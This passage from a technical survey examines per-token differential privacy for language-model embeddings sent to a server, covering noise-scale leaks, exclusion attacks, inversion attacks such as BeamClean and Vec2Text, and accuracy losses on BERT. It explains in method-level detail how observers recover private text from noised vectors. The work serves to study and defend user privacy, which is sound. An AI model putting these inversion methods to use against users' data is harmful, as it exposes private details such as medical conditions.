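*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) gives the classic example of this kind of leak. It considers publishing the median of five numbers between 0 and 100, with noise proportional to how far changing one entry could move the median. For the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, no single change can move the median, so no noise is added and the answer is exactly 0. For 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, the median is also 0, but changing one entry could move it to 100, so the noise is large. The two lists differ in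 only one entry, yet any answer other than 0 rules out the first.

Their remedy lets the noise scale vary, but only slightly between neighbouring inputs. For Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions, with a privacy budget near 1 and δ = 1e-5, their sufficient condition allows neighbouring inputs' scales to differ by about 0.006%. PeCL's scales differ by up to a factor of ten. The remedy works for a median because the noise scale can grow gradually over many small changes to the database. Under local differential privacy, all tokens are neighbours, so the scale can vary almost not at all across the whole vocabulary.

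Other methods have the same weakness. *PrivTune* (2025), a system for fine-tuning across a device and a cloud server, adds less noise to tokens that matter more for the task. The server can therefore tell from the noise scale which words are important, and in a medical task these are likely to include "lupus". *SA-ADP* (2025) scales noise by sensitivity during training. On a network-traffic dataset, it reports an ε of 0.19 with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 1.72 and 76.5% for DP-SGD. A standard ε depends on the data that gets the least noise, so adding noise only to sensitive tokens can't lower it. The 0.19 probably applies only to those tokens.

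### The exclusion attack

An observer can identify any token that PeCL sends without noise by looking up its vector in the embedding table. The observer also learns that every noisy vector belongs to a token with a nonzero score.

In *One-sided Differential Privacy*, Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues (2017) call this an exclusion attack. Their example is a smart building that lets people look up each other's location but hides anyone who is in the smokers' lounge, the only sensitive location. If Alice searches for Bob and gets no answer, she knows he is there, because the system withholds an answer only for people in the lounge.

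A mechanism is φ-free from exclusion attacks if seeing its output raises an observer's odds that a record has a sensitive value x, rather than any other value y, by a factor of at most e^φ. A system that publishes every harmless record and hides the rest fails for every φ, because an observer can rule out every harmless value for a hidden record.

Under this definition, PeCL also differs from personalised differential privacy, an established framework in which records have different budgets. Doudalis and colleagues point out that each record's budget in that framework must be public and independent of the record's value, whereas PeCL computes the budget from the value.

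### Who computes the scores

Calculating surprise requires running a language model over the clean text. PeCL uses the seven-billion-parameter model being trained, so the trainer has access to all the text before noise is added. The trainer also uses clean tokens in the unlearning loss. PeCL's noise therefore cannot hide the text from the trainer, whatever σ is. It may limit what the finished model memorises, which membership and extraction attacks would test.

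A user who wants privacy from the server would have to score the text on their own device. If that device can run a large model well enough to score every word, the user has less need of the server, at least for answering questions. A small local model could do the scoring, though its surprise scores would differ from the large model's. PrivTune's scores for classification tasks use word statistics, which take much less computation.

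### Hiding the scale of the noise

The leak through σ has a simple partial repair. The device can divide each noised vector by its own σ before sending it, which gives

clip(e, C)/σ + N(0, I).

Every vector now carries noise with standard deviation 1, so its scale reveals nothing. What varies is the length of the clean part, which is at most C/σ. Two tokens a and b can then be at most C/σₐ + C/σ_b apart, and since the noise has standard deviation 1, that sum is μ for the pair. With PeCL's noise scales and δ = 1e-5:

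| Pair of tokens | μ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Both score 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.8 |
| One scores 0.9, the other 0.1 | 0.97 | 4.2 |
| Both score 0.1 | 1.71 | 8.3 |

This guarantee holds, but it is weaker than PeCL claims. "lup" has a budget near 1 only when compared with other high-scoring tokens. Compared with an ordinary word, the bound is 4.2, because an observer can still notice that the signal is unusually faint. The server also no longer knows which vectors are the noisiest, so it can't weight them accordingly.

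The repair requires each token's score to depend only on that token. If the score is based on surprise, changing one token also changes the scores of the tokens after it. Each of those tokens can contribute a μ of up to 0.93, and the contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In a text of 100 tokens, the worst-case ε for changing the first token would be above 80.

*Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) follows the same principle in training. It gives sensitive tokens a larger weight in the loss than most other tokens, then applies DP-SGD to the whole record. The usual privacy calculation still applies because the weighting happens before clipping and the noise does not depend on the tokens.

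### Budgets from a public rule

A noise scale leaks nothing if the server could have predicted it without seeing the text. For example, on a hospital form, the device could give a budget of 1 to every token in the "name" and "diagnosis" fields and 10 to every other token. Any two tokens in the same field would then get the same σ, and the ordinary proof would hold. But even "None" in the diagnosis field would get heavy noise, which reduces accuracy, and a disease mentioned under "travel history" would get little noise and so less privacy. This method doesn't work for free text, which has no fields.

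A public budget can reveal information about a person's secret if the secret influenced it. *Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives the example of employees with poor performance scores, who may ask for more protection than their colleagues. The method hides each employee's choice by publishing a copy of the employee for every possible budget, and only the data curator knows which copy is real. If budgets run from 0.001 to 1.000 in steps of 0.001, each employee has 1,000 public copies. This works because analysts see only noisy totals. It does not work for split inference, where the server must know which vectors to feed into the model.

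The gain from varying budgets may also be modest. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) studied the estimation of a mean from people with different privacy requirements. A single effective budget, chosen with a simple threshold, gave most of the benefit, and full personalisation added only a limited constant factor. Estimating a mean is very different from processing a sentence with a language model, so this result doesn't show that a uniform budget would outperform per-token budgets, but it is a reason to test a well-chosen uniform budget first.

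### Equal noise within a class

*STAMP* sorts tokens into four public groups according to whether they are sensitive and whether they matter for the task. Sensitive tokens get a relative budget of 2 if they matter for the task and 1 if they don't. Other tokens get 4 if they matter and 3 if they don't. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and *STAMP* does not claim they are optimal.

The guarantee compares only texts with the same sequence of groups, so it doesn't hide that sequence. For "Maria has lupus" in a medical task, the server might learn that the text contains a name the task doesn't need, a filler word, and then two pieces of a sensitive and relevant term, though it would still have to work out which term. How much that protects Maria depends on the size and variety of the group. If the relevant sensitive group held mostly disease names, the server would learn that she had mentioned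 a disease, which may be most of what she wanted to keep private. Adding harmless words to the group would hide this, but those words would then get the extra noise that the grouping was supposed to avoid.

Using classes can also reduce the noise, which needs to cover only the distance between members of the same class. If no two disease names were more than C apart after clipping, half the usual noise would give them the same budget.

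The proof assumes that both the task and the grouping are public, which is a strong assumption in practice. STAMP suggests finding sensitive words with named-entity recognisers, but these tools often use context, for example to tell the month of May from a person called May, and the grouping then depends on the private text. In question answering, the task is the question itself, so the guarantee on the accompanying document holds only if the question is public.

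### A promise limited to listed words

A designer can also guarantee privacy for only some tokens. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) use a policy function that marks each token as private or not. Texts count as neighbours if they differ in private tokens, so "My ID is 123" must be hard to tell from "My ID is 456", but "Hello there" can be easy to tell from "Hi there".

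They tested this in training, with a small recurrent network (an older type of language model) and a version of DP-SGD that adds noise only to computations involving private tokens. On Wikipedia text, with digits treated as private, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word) was 61 without privacy, 306 with DP-SGD and 160 with the selective version, both at ε of about 4.9. On simulated customer-service chats, which had more kinds of private information, the improvement was small. Perplexity was 3.1 without privacy, 11.8 with DP-SGD and 10.4 with the selective version, though the two DP versions had slightly different budgets.

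The weak point is the rule that marks the tokens. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* shows that selective training with an imperfect rule gives no meaningful guarantee for the secrets the rule misses, and that attackers can extract them from the model. A perfect rule would make the noise unnecessary, since the user could delete the marked words and reach ε = 0 for them. Deletion still reveals that something was there, but this is acceptable for the paper's goal, which is to hide a social security number, not the fact that someone typed one.

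One-sided differential privacy also hides the fact that a record is sensitive. Doudalis and colleagues limit how well an observer can distinguish a sensitive record from any other record, including a harmless one, and give harmless records no protection. Their basic method withholds all sensitive records and releases each harmless one with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is 63% at ε = 1 and 9.5% at ε = 0.1. Applied to a text, it would send some words unchanged and blank the others. If a tenth of the words are sensitive, a blank hides a sensitive word 23% of the time at ε = 1, and 86% at ε = 4. At ε = 1 the method would also blank 37% of the harmless words, which would leave many sentences unreadable.

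This calculation treats the words as independent. In *Privacy Leakage over Dependent Attributes in One-Sided Differential Privacy*, Lee and Smith (2021) calculated what a withheld record reveals about a related one. Suppose the name of Maria's illness is sensitive 90% of the time when the name of her specialist is, and 10% of the time otherwise. At ε = 1, seeing a blank in place of the illness raises the odds that the specialist's name is sensitive by a factor of 2.2. If the illness is blank in five requests, each with fresh randomness, the factor is 8.5, close to its limit of 9.

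*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* deletes the words the rule marks and trains with DP-SGD on the passages that may still contain secrets. The noise from DP-SGD reduces the harm from errors in the rule. If the rule misses a share γ of secrets, the budget for a randomly drawn secret falls from ε to ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)). With γ = 5%, a budget of 1 becomes 0.08, and a budget of 10 becomes 7.0. A device could do the same with embeddings by replacing listed words with a filler token and adding noise of the same scale to every vector, filler included. A secret that the rule missed would still have the ordinary token-level guarantee. But if Maria asks about lupus, the model can't tell what her question is about once "lupus" is deleted.

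## What an observer can recover from noised embeddings

Without noise, an observer who has the embedding table can look up almost every token. With noise, the simplest attack is to clip every row as the device does and guess the token whose clipped row is closest to the noised vector. Its success depends on the noise scale, the number of rows and the distances between them.

### Guessing the nearest token

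Let a be the clipped embedding of the true token, b that of another token, and D the distance between them. The noised vector ends up closer to b than to a if the noise moves it more than D/2 in the direction from a toward b. The noise in any one direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so this happens with probability Φ(−D/(2σ)).

In a table of 50,000 embeddings, each of length C and perpendicular to all the others, any two are 1.41C apart. At ε = 10, σ is 1.00C, and each wrong token has a 24% chance of being closer to the noised embedding than the right one is, so about 12,000 wrong tokens are closer on average. At ε = 100, σ is 0.19C, the chance is about 1 in 11,000, and about 5 wrong tokens are closer on average.

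| ε | σ | Wrong tokens closer than the right one, on average | How often the right token is closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00C | 12,000 | 0.09% |
| 20 | 0.58C | 5,600 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.30C | 460 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.19C | 5 | 84% |

The average of 5 in the last row makes the attack look weaker than it is. In 84% of draws no wrong token is closer than the correct one, and the average comes mostly from a few draws in which dozens or hundreds of wrong tokens are closer.

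If all tokens are equally likely, no method does better on this table than choosing the closest row, because with Gaussian noise that row also belongs to the most probable token. The curve for Gaussian differential privacy limits the share of tokens an observer can identify with any table. At ε = 10, that limit is about 1.8% for tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000.

The rows of a real embedding table cannot all be perpendicular, since 4,096 dimensions have room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors. Random directions would be nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, but in a trained model, words with similar meanings tend to have embeddings close together. If the embeddings of "arthritis" and "rheumatism" were 0.3C apart, the noised embedding of one would be closer to the other word's embedding than to its original 44% of the time at ε = 10 and 21%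 of the time at ε = 100.

Near-synonyms therefore lower the rate of exact matches without giving Maria much more privacy. An observer who reads "arthritis" where she wrote "rheumatism" has learned almost everything that mattered, but in attack papers that guess usually counts as a failure.

### Adding a language model

Nearest-neighbour decoding ignores the rest of the sentence, so the preceding words "Maria has" do not make it favour "lupus" over "carburettor". An observer can use a language model to estimate how likely each candidate token is given the tokens before it. The observer then multiplies that probability by the likelihood of the noised vector under each candidate and picks the candidate with the largest product.

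The privacy loss between two tokens is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the noised embedding changes their odds. At ε = 10, the average loss between the true token and one with a perpendicular embedding is 1, so the noised embedding typically multiplies the odds in favor of the true token by about 2.7. Picking one token out of 50,000 equally likely ones takes a loss of roughly ln 50,000, or 10.8. At ε = 100, the average loss is 28, well above that, so the simple attack mostly succeeds.

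An observer who knows the surrounding words needs less evidence from the noised vector to identify a token. If those words leave 20 equally likely candidates with mutually perpendicular embeddings, the observer picks the right one 23% of the time at ε = 10. Context alone would give 5%, and the vector alone 0.09%.

Weak evidence from many positions also adds up. Suppose an observer is choosing between two readings of Maria's message, one about lupus and one about asthma, which differ in ten tokens. With perpendicular embeddings at ε = 10, the observer would choose correctly 76% of the time using one of those positions and 98.7% of the time using all ten. A language model can supply plausible readings to compare, since almost all sequences of ten tokens are gibberish. The token-level guarantee doesn't limit this accumulation, because it covers a change in only one token.

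*On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) derives the best possible attacks, with and without context, on methods that replace each token with another. The attack without context picks the original token that is most probable given its replacement. The attack with context also uses the surrounding replacements, which makes the exact calculation intractable for real text, so the paper approximates its success rate.

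### BeamClean

In *BeamClean*, Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a practical attack on noised input embeddings. They assume the observer has the noised vectors and the embedding table, but not the model's weights, its training data or the details of the noise. An intruder on the server who can read only the first layer's inputs could be in this position.

The attack works through the text from left to right, keeping a short list of candidate openings. At each position, it re-estimates the noise from the current candidates, then extends each candidate with every token in the vocabulary. It scores each extension by multiplying the candidate's previous score, the likelihood of the noised vector given the new token, and the language model's probability for that token. It keeps only the highest-scoring extensions, 20 in the main experiment, for the next position.

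The language model was Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with the same vocabulary size as Llama 3 8B. In the main tests the target was the same model, so the observer did in effect have its weights. Another test used Llama to attack embeddings from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The table gives the share of tokens recovered (personal details in the third row) at the ε stated in the paper.

| Text and noise | Stated ε | Nearest neighbour | BeamClean |
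|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs from the MSR Paraphrase Corpus, Gaussian | 15 | 42.1% | 74.3% |
| The same, Laplace | 8.5 | 18% | 86% |
| Personal details in the PAPILLON dataset, Laplace | 8.5 | 1.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-2 embeddings of the paraphrase corpus, Laplace | 9.6 | 17% | 77% |

The third row matters most for a user like Maria. Someone who tested only the nearest-neighbour attack would conclude that the noise hid 98% of personal details, but a better attack recovered most of them.

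The GPT-2 test was easier than a real attack in that Kale and colleagues limited the vocabulary. They kept only tokens with a counterpart in both models, since the two models split text differently, and then only those that occur in the corpus. The attack also has weaknesses. An early mistake can distort the language model's predictions for the rest of the text, and the search takes a lot of computation on long texts.

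The ε values in this table are probably not comparable with those used earlier for clipped embeddings. With 128,256 perpendicular rows of length C, nearest-neighbour decoding would recover well under 1% of tokens at ε = 15. Recovering 42% would take an ε of about 70, and near-synonyms would raise that figure. The paper's appendix gives the classical noise formula, with the caveat that it is valid only for ε below 1, but does not give the sensitivity or δ used for the results.

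Kale and colleagues mention a Laplace scale of 0.6 for what appears to be the GPT-2 run at ε ≈ 9.6, which implies a sensitivity of about 5.8 (0.6 × 9.6). Laplace noise requires the L1 sensitivity, but the L1 distance between two GPT-2 rows of 768 numbers is typically more than ten times 5.8, so the true ε was probably above 50. This would be the same kind of error that Habernal found in ADePT. The comparison between the two attacks still holds because both were tested against the same noise, but the results do not show that an attacker can recover three-quarters of a text under Gaussian noise with a correctly calculated ε of 15.

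All four authors work for Protopia AI, a company with its own method of disguising embeddings, which learns a transformation that depends on the whole text. In their abstract, they recommend learned methods of this kind over noise that ignores the input, but they tested none in their experiments.

Learned methods can fail too. *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) describes a learned transformation of the input embeddings for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. An attacker who could submit chosen texts and see the resulting vectors recovered every content token, and the paper's own score for how well the method hides text did not reflect this failure. The attack transferred between all 42 pairs of trained versions tested, so keeping one's own version secret would not have helped. The method has no ε, so it provides no bound on what a better attack could recover.

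### Tests of DP-Forward

Du and colleagues tested their noise against three kinds of attack. The first was inversion of BERT's input embeddings, with success measured as the share of the original tokens recovered. They tried the nearest-neighbour search described above, and also a method that gave each position a continuous weight for every token in the vocabulary and adjusted the weights by gradient descent until the resulting embeddings matched the observed ones.

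| Method | Nearest neighbour: SST-2 | IMDb | QQP | Gradient-based: SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DP-SGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Noised embeddings | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

IMDb, like SST-2, consists of film reviews, and QQP contains pairs of questions from Quora. DP-SGD gave essentially no protection, because it adds no noise to the embeddings of later texts. On noised embeddings, the more elaborate attack did slightly worse than the simple one. This is expected, because for a single input vector with Gaussian noise, the nearest row of the embedding matrix is already the best guess unless the attacker knows something about the text.

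Neither attack used such knowledge, so the rates of 0.14 to 0.25 are a lower bound on what an observer could recover. BeamClean's results suggest that the true rate could be several times higher. The noise level is also hard to express as a per-token ε, because Du and colleagues report a central ε of about 8, after the shuffling conversion described earlier. The local ε of a single text is larger.

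In the second test, an attacker tried to infer an attribute of a text instead of its words. A small neural network was trained on 20,000 IMDb reviews to predict a film's genre from the embedding of a review, then tested on 3,300 reviews from SST-2. It was right 69% of the time without privacy and 54% with DP-SGD. With noised embeddings it was right 28% of the time, because it answered "action" for practically every review. It had learned nothing useful, but the classifier may be as responsible for that as the noise. Du and colleagues tried only one attacker on one attribute, and genre is a stand-in for something like authorship.

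The third test was membership inference by people who query the finished model. One attack classifies a text as training data if the model's confidence in its answer exceeds a threshold. The other does so if the entropy of the model's prediction (how evenly it spreads probability over the possible answers) falls below a threshold. To make the attacks easier, Du and colleagues dropped or replaced some tokens in the texts not used for training. The earlier results used a token budget of 8 on the input embeddings. The table adds larger budgets and the second token-level design, again as accuracy on SST-2.

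| Token-level ε | Noise on input embeddings: entropy | Confidence | Noise in the first attention layer: entropy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 54.5% | 51.6% |
| 16 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 55.2% | 51.9% |
| 24 | 55.2% | 51.6% | 55.9% | 52.3% |
| No noise | 65.9% | 64.5% | 65.9% | 64.5% |

Tripling the budget raised the accuracies by less than two points, which is within sampling error. The SST-2 test set has only 872 examples. With an equal number of training examples, and half of the total set aside to choose the threshold, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The drop from about 65% is real, but the stated budgets are too low because they omit a factor of two in the sensitivity, so a guarantee stated as 8 may be as weak as 19.

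Membership inference can fail even when the server can easily recover the model's inputs. Even with a per-token privacy budget of 24, membership inference did little better than guessing, but a good attack on the noised vectors, helped by a language model, would probably recover many tokens.

### Vectors from deeper layers

If the user's device runs some layers before it sends anything, the server receives vectors that already mix each token with its context, so nearest-neighbour search on the embedding table no longer works directly. *What Does the Server See?* describes an attack that a server can use if it knows the device's layers. The attack starts with random embeddings, runs them through the same layers, and adjusts the embeddings until the output matches what the device sent. It then looks up the nearest row of the embedding table for each position.

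With five blocks of layers on the device and no noise, the attack recovered more than 98% of tokens for most models, including on medical conversations. It took about 40 seconds for a 100-token query on one consumer graphics card.

Running more blocks on the device reduced recovery somewhat. On Qwen3-0.6B, with half of the values in each vector set to zero as a further defence, recovery on general questions fell from 99% of tokens with two blocks to 70% with seven. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* found a similar trend with a much weaker attack, which recovered about 59% of tokens with two layers on the device, 44% with four and 35% with eight. The paper calls these rates a lower bound because the attack predicted each token separately, without using a language model.

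The same amount of Gaussian noise affected models very differently. The next table shows the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct on the general questions in *What Does the Server See?* when noise was added to the output of the device's last block.

| Noise intensity | Qwen3-0.6B | Falcon3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 95.6% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 78.7% |

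This noise provides no ε guarantee because nothing bounds the length of the vectors. Noise of intensity 1 hid almost everything from an attacker on Qwen but little on Falcon, probably in part because the two models' vectors differ in size. Clipping the vectors and scaling the noise to the clipping bound avoids this problem. The noise that defeated the attack on Qwen also ruined Qwen's answers.

*LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) shows that token recovery depends on the kind of text. The same attack on GPT-2, split after six layers, recovered every token of a set of clinical notes, 65% of tokens in computer code and 63% in Wikipedia text. The notes came from templates, so much of their wording was predictable, and real doctors' notes might be harder to recover. As a baseline, the suite also reports the share of tokens an attacker could have guessed anyway, which ranged from 2.6% to 20.3% across the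 kinds of text. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 to compressed vectors lowered recovery from 19–69% to 10–55%, depending on the depth of the split.

### Sentence embeddings

Much of the literature on "embedding inversion" is about sentence embeddings, not per-token input embeddings. A sentence embedding is one vector that summarises a whole text, used for instance to search a database for similar documents. An observer cannot look it up in a table, because there is no list of all possible texts.

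*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which trains a model to write a text that fits a given embedding. The model repeatedly corrects its draft by comparing the draft's embedding with the target. Vec2Text recovered 66% of a set of short Quora questions word for word, but did less well on longer texts. A little noise seemed to stop it, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate sharply lowered its scores, while searches over the noised vectors worked almost as well as before.

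Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* why the noise was so effective against this particular attack. If the embedding service adds noise to everything, the attacker compares a noisy target with a noisy version of the draft, and the two noises combine. For 768 coordinates at σ = 0.01, the combined noise has a length of about 0.39, against 0.28 for the target's own noise. As the draft improves, the remaining difference is mostly noise, and the attacker's corrections start to fit that noise.

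Wang and colleagues first train a network to remove the noise, using only noisy vectors. They can do this because, for Gaussian noise of known scale, Stein's unbiased risk estimate estimates a denoiser's average error without the clean data. An attacker can measure the noise scale to within about 1% by sending the same text ten times. They then train Vec2Text on the cleaned vectors. This raised BLEU, a score for word overlap with the original text, by about 154% compared with training Vec2Text on the noisy vectors.

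The defence they broke added extremely little noise by the standards of differential privacy. If the embeddings have length 1, as is common, σ = 0.01 gives μ = 200 and an ε of about 21,000 for the text. Their result shows the risk of choosing a noise level by testing it against one attack. Their numbers don't carry over to clipped token embeddings, because there the observer can compare the noised vectors with the clean rows of the embedding table and doesn't need to learn a denoiser.

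### Measured privacy loss and nominal epsilon

An ε calculated from a proof is an upper bound on the privacy loss, and an attack gives a lower bound. *DP-Fusion* (2025), which presents a method for rewriting documents privately, states a theoretical guarantee and separately tests the method with an attack. The attacker sees the rewritten document and a list of candidate secrets, and must identify the one that was in the original.

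Li and colleagues used a similar game to compare six text-rewriting programs. An attacker receives one rewritten text and a set of possible originals and guesses which one produced it. One attacker is a language model that judges which original is closest in wording and meaning. The other converts all the texts to embeddings and picks the original whose embedding is nearest to the rewritten text's. The wrong candidates are mainly texts unlike the true original, which makes the attacker's task easier and so reveals more of the leakage.

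An attacker's success rate gives a lower bound on the real ε. In the simplified case where k originals are equally likely and δ is 0, a guarantee of ε limits the attacker's success rate to e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1). If an attacker picks correctly 90% of the time among ten candidates, the real ε is therefore at least ln(0.9 × 9/0.1), or about 4.4.

Programs with the same nominal ε differed greatly on this measure. At ε = 10, one program returned an empty text for a product review, which reveals almost nothing, while another kept several of the original words. Nominal ε therefore can't be used to rank text-rewriting programs, though each value may still be a valid upper bound on privacy loss.

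Games of this kind cannot confirm a large ε. If the attacker were right in all of 1,000 rounds with ten candidates, that result would prove only that ε is at least about 8, with 95% confidence. Average success also understates the loss that the formal definition counts. For Gaussian noise at ε = 10 and δ = 1e-5, the best possible observer guesses correctly between the two most distant embeddings 84% of the time, which by the same formula corresponds to an ε of only 1.7. The noise is calibrated exactly, so the proof is not loose. The gap arises because the budget of 10 depends on outputs that occur about three times in 100,000 under one token and about once in a billion under the other, too rarely for a practical test to see enough of them.

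A high recovery rate at a large ε is consistent with the theorem, which limits how far an output can shift the observer's odds but does not guarantee that a given share of tokens stays hidden. At ε = 15, the odds can rise by a factor of up to e^15, about 3.3 million. A token with a starting chance of 1 in 128,256 could reach 96%, even if the observer knew nothing about the text. Gaussian noise typically reveals much less than this, but context raises the starting odds. If the language model gives a word a 5% chance, a factor of 170 is enough to reach 90%. Any recovery rate also includes words the observer would have guessed without the vectors, which the guarantee does not cover.

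Recovering tokens would contradict the theorem only if the success rate exceeded what the guarantee allows for an observer with the same prior knowledge. For example, if 20 tokens are equally likely at some position and the rest of the text is known, no observer can pick the right one more than about 8% of the time at a token budget of 1. An attack that consistently exceeded this rate would show that the sensitivity, the noise or the code was wrong. A constructed counterexample showed such an error in ADePT.

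A low recovery rate for one attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail. From the same vectors, nearest-neighbour decoding recovered 1.9% of personal details and BeamClean recovered 60%. An average over all tokens can also hide which ones were recovered. If an attack recovers 5% of the tokens in a medical letter, those could be filler words or the diagnosis. A near miss, such as "arthritis" for "lupus", usually counts as a failure. Gu and colleagues measure privacy in both of the usual ways, by finding the row of the embedding table most similar to each noised vector and by hiding each token in turn and having BERT predict it from the others. The first method ignores the context and the second ignores the noised vector at the hidden position, but an attacker would use both the context and the vector.

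## What the noise costs in model accuracy

Noise that hides a token from the server's operator also removes information that the server's model uses. The loss of accuracy depends mostly on the norm of the noise vector relative to that of the embedding, and on whether the task requires the general meaning of a text or its exact words.

### The length of the noise

A vector of d independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d, because its expected squared length is dσ². With 4,096 coordinates, that is 64σ. At a per-token privacy budget of ε = 10, σ is 1.00C, where C is the clipping bound, so the noise is about 64C long, while the clipped embedding is at most C long.

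Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For an embedding of length C, the cosine between the clean and the noised vector is about

C / √(C² + dσ²).

At ε = 10, the cosine similarity between a token's clean and noised vectors averages 1/64, or about 0.016, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 across noise draws. For roughly one token in six, the noised vector points slightly away from the clean one.

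| Token-level ε | σ | Noise length, d = 4,096 | Cosine, d = 4,096 | Cosine, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.46C | 477C | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.00C | 64C | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 0.19C | 12C | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.049C | 3.1C | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 3,000 | 0.027C | 1.7C | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.5 in 4,096 dimensions takes a token budget of about 3,000, which promises nothing of practical value.

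The number of coordinates changes the cosine between the clean and noised vectors but not the privacy guarantee, because an observer who compares the noised vector with rows of the embedding table can ignore most of the noise. A network's layers were not trained to make that comparison, so noise in every direction affects them. At ε = 100, the cosine is 0.08, but nearest-neighbour search would find the right token 84% of the time in a table of 50,000 perpendicular rows. The server could run the same search and give its model the clean row it found. At budgets that large, part of the accuracy loss therefore comes from how the model processes the vector, which still contains enough information to identify the token most of the time.

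### Normalisation and attention

Ignoring some learned weights, Llama rescales every vector to a length of 64 before its first attention layer. A clean embedding therefore reaches the layer as a signal of length 64, but with noise at ε = 10, the signal has a length of only about 1 and the noise about 64.

The residual connection carries the noised vector around the layer at its full length, about 64 times that of a clean embedding. Normalisation fixes the scale of the layer's input, so the layer's output is roughly its usual size and adds little to such a long vector. The server can scale the vector down to an ordinary length beforehand without weakening the privacy guarantee. The layer's output then has its usual weight in the sum, but the layer still computes it mostly from noise.

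Attention determines how much each token draws on the others. The layer multiplies the vectors by weight matrices to produce "queries" and "keys", and scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. Suppose for simplicity that the matrices leave the vectors unchanged, and that C and σ are both 1. If a and b are the clean embeddings and z and w their noise, the score is

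(a + z)·(b + w) = a·b + a·w + z·b + z·w.

The first term is the useful one, and it lies between −1 and 1. The two middle terms each have a standard deviation of at most 1. The last term is the sum of 4,096 products of independent noise values, so its standard deviation is 64. The attention weights therefore depend almost entirely on which noise vectors happen to align, and the layer takes a nearly random weighted average of the text.

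Real weight matrices do better than this. An attention head in Llama 3 8B projects each vector onto 128 coordinates, which discards the noise in all other directions. If all the useful signal lay within those 128 directions, the last term would have a standard deviation of about 11, still far more than the signal. Fine-tuning on noised vectors can push the matrices towards such directions. This is probably one reason why fine-tuned models perform better on noised input than models that were not fine-tuned.

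### Why classifiers suffer less than text generators

A classifier can reduce the noise by averaging over many tokens. Suppose that, along the direction that separates good film reviews from bad ones, the clean tokens of a good review average +0.1C and those of a bad review −0.1C. With σ = C, a classifier that sees one noised token is right 54% of the time. Averaging 100 tokens cuts the noise to 0.1C and raises accuracy to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%. Real accuracy would be lower because real words vary too. The server's operator also learns the review's class, which a token-level guarantee allows.

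Text generation gives the model fewer relevant tokens over which to average out the noise. If Maria asks which drugs she should avoid with lupus, the answer depends on two tokens, and the rest of her message may do little to help the model recover them. If the noise makes the model read "lupus" as "asthma", it will write fluent advice about the wrong disease. The model also has to pick each word from the whole vocabulary, and a wrong word early in the answer becomes context for the later ones.

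Averaging over tokens cannot recover the accuracy lost under a text-level guarantee, because that guarantee also covers the combined shift in all the token embeddings. With Gaussian noise, the probability of correctly guessing which of two equally likely texts produced an output is at most Φ(μ/2). This limit also applies to a classifier that answers yes or no from a noised text. On a test set with equal numbers of both answers and δ = 1e-5, no model can exceed 55% accuracy at a text-level ε of 1, 68% at 4 or 80% at 8.

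### The experiments on BERT

In the main controlled experiment to date, Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. They trained it on 67,349 film-review sentences from SST-2, 25,000 longer reviews from IMDb and 363,846 question pairs from QQP, which are labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Each run made three passes over the data with C = 1, δ = 1e-5 and a text length of 128 tokens.

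The researchers tried adding noise to the input embeddings, to the output of one of six selected layers, or to BERT's final output, a single vector that summarises the text. In each case they scaled everything that would receive noise to a total length of C, so the privacy guarantee applied to the whole text. They also added noise to the test texts.

To compare this with DP-SGD, they randomised the labels and used shuffling, the method described earlier, to turn a local ε into a central one. With N users, the calculation treats each processing step as a random draw that picks a given user with probability 1/N, which reduces the budget of that step to

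ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/N).

For small ε, the privacy loss of one step is about ε/N. The losses of the N steps in one pass add up roughly in proportion to √N, so the total is on the order of ε/√N, where √N is about 260 for SST-2. This reduction shrinks quickly for larger budgets because e^ε grows so fast. At ε = 10, the loss from a single step on SST-2 can be 0.28, whereas ε/N is only 0.00015. Du and colleagues therefore calculated the totals numerically.

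The table gives test accuracy in percent at a central ε of about 1 and about 8.

| Where the noise goes | SST-2 | IMDb | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 60.6 / 62.8 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 65.3 / 65.9 |
| After layer 1 | 79.7 / 80.7 | 50.0 / 50.2 | 78.6 / 79.1 |
| After layer 3 | 81.0 / 84.6 | 75.3 / 75.5 | 85.1 / 86.1 |
| After layer 7 | 86.2 / 88.7 | 77.7 / 79.2 | 88.4 / 89.3 |
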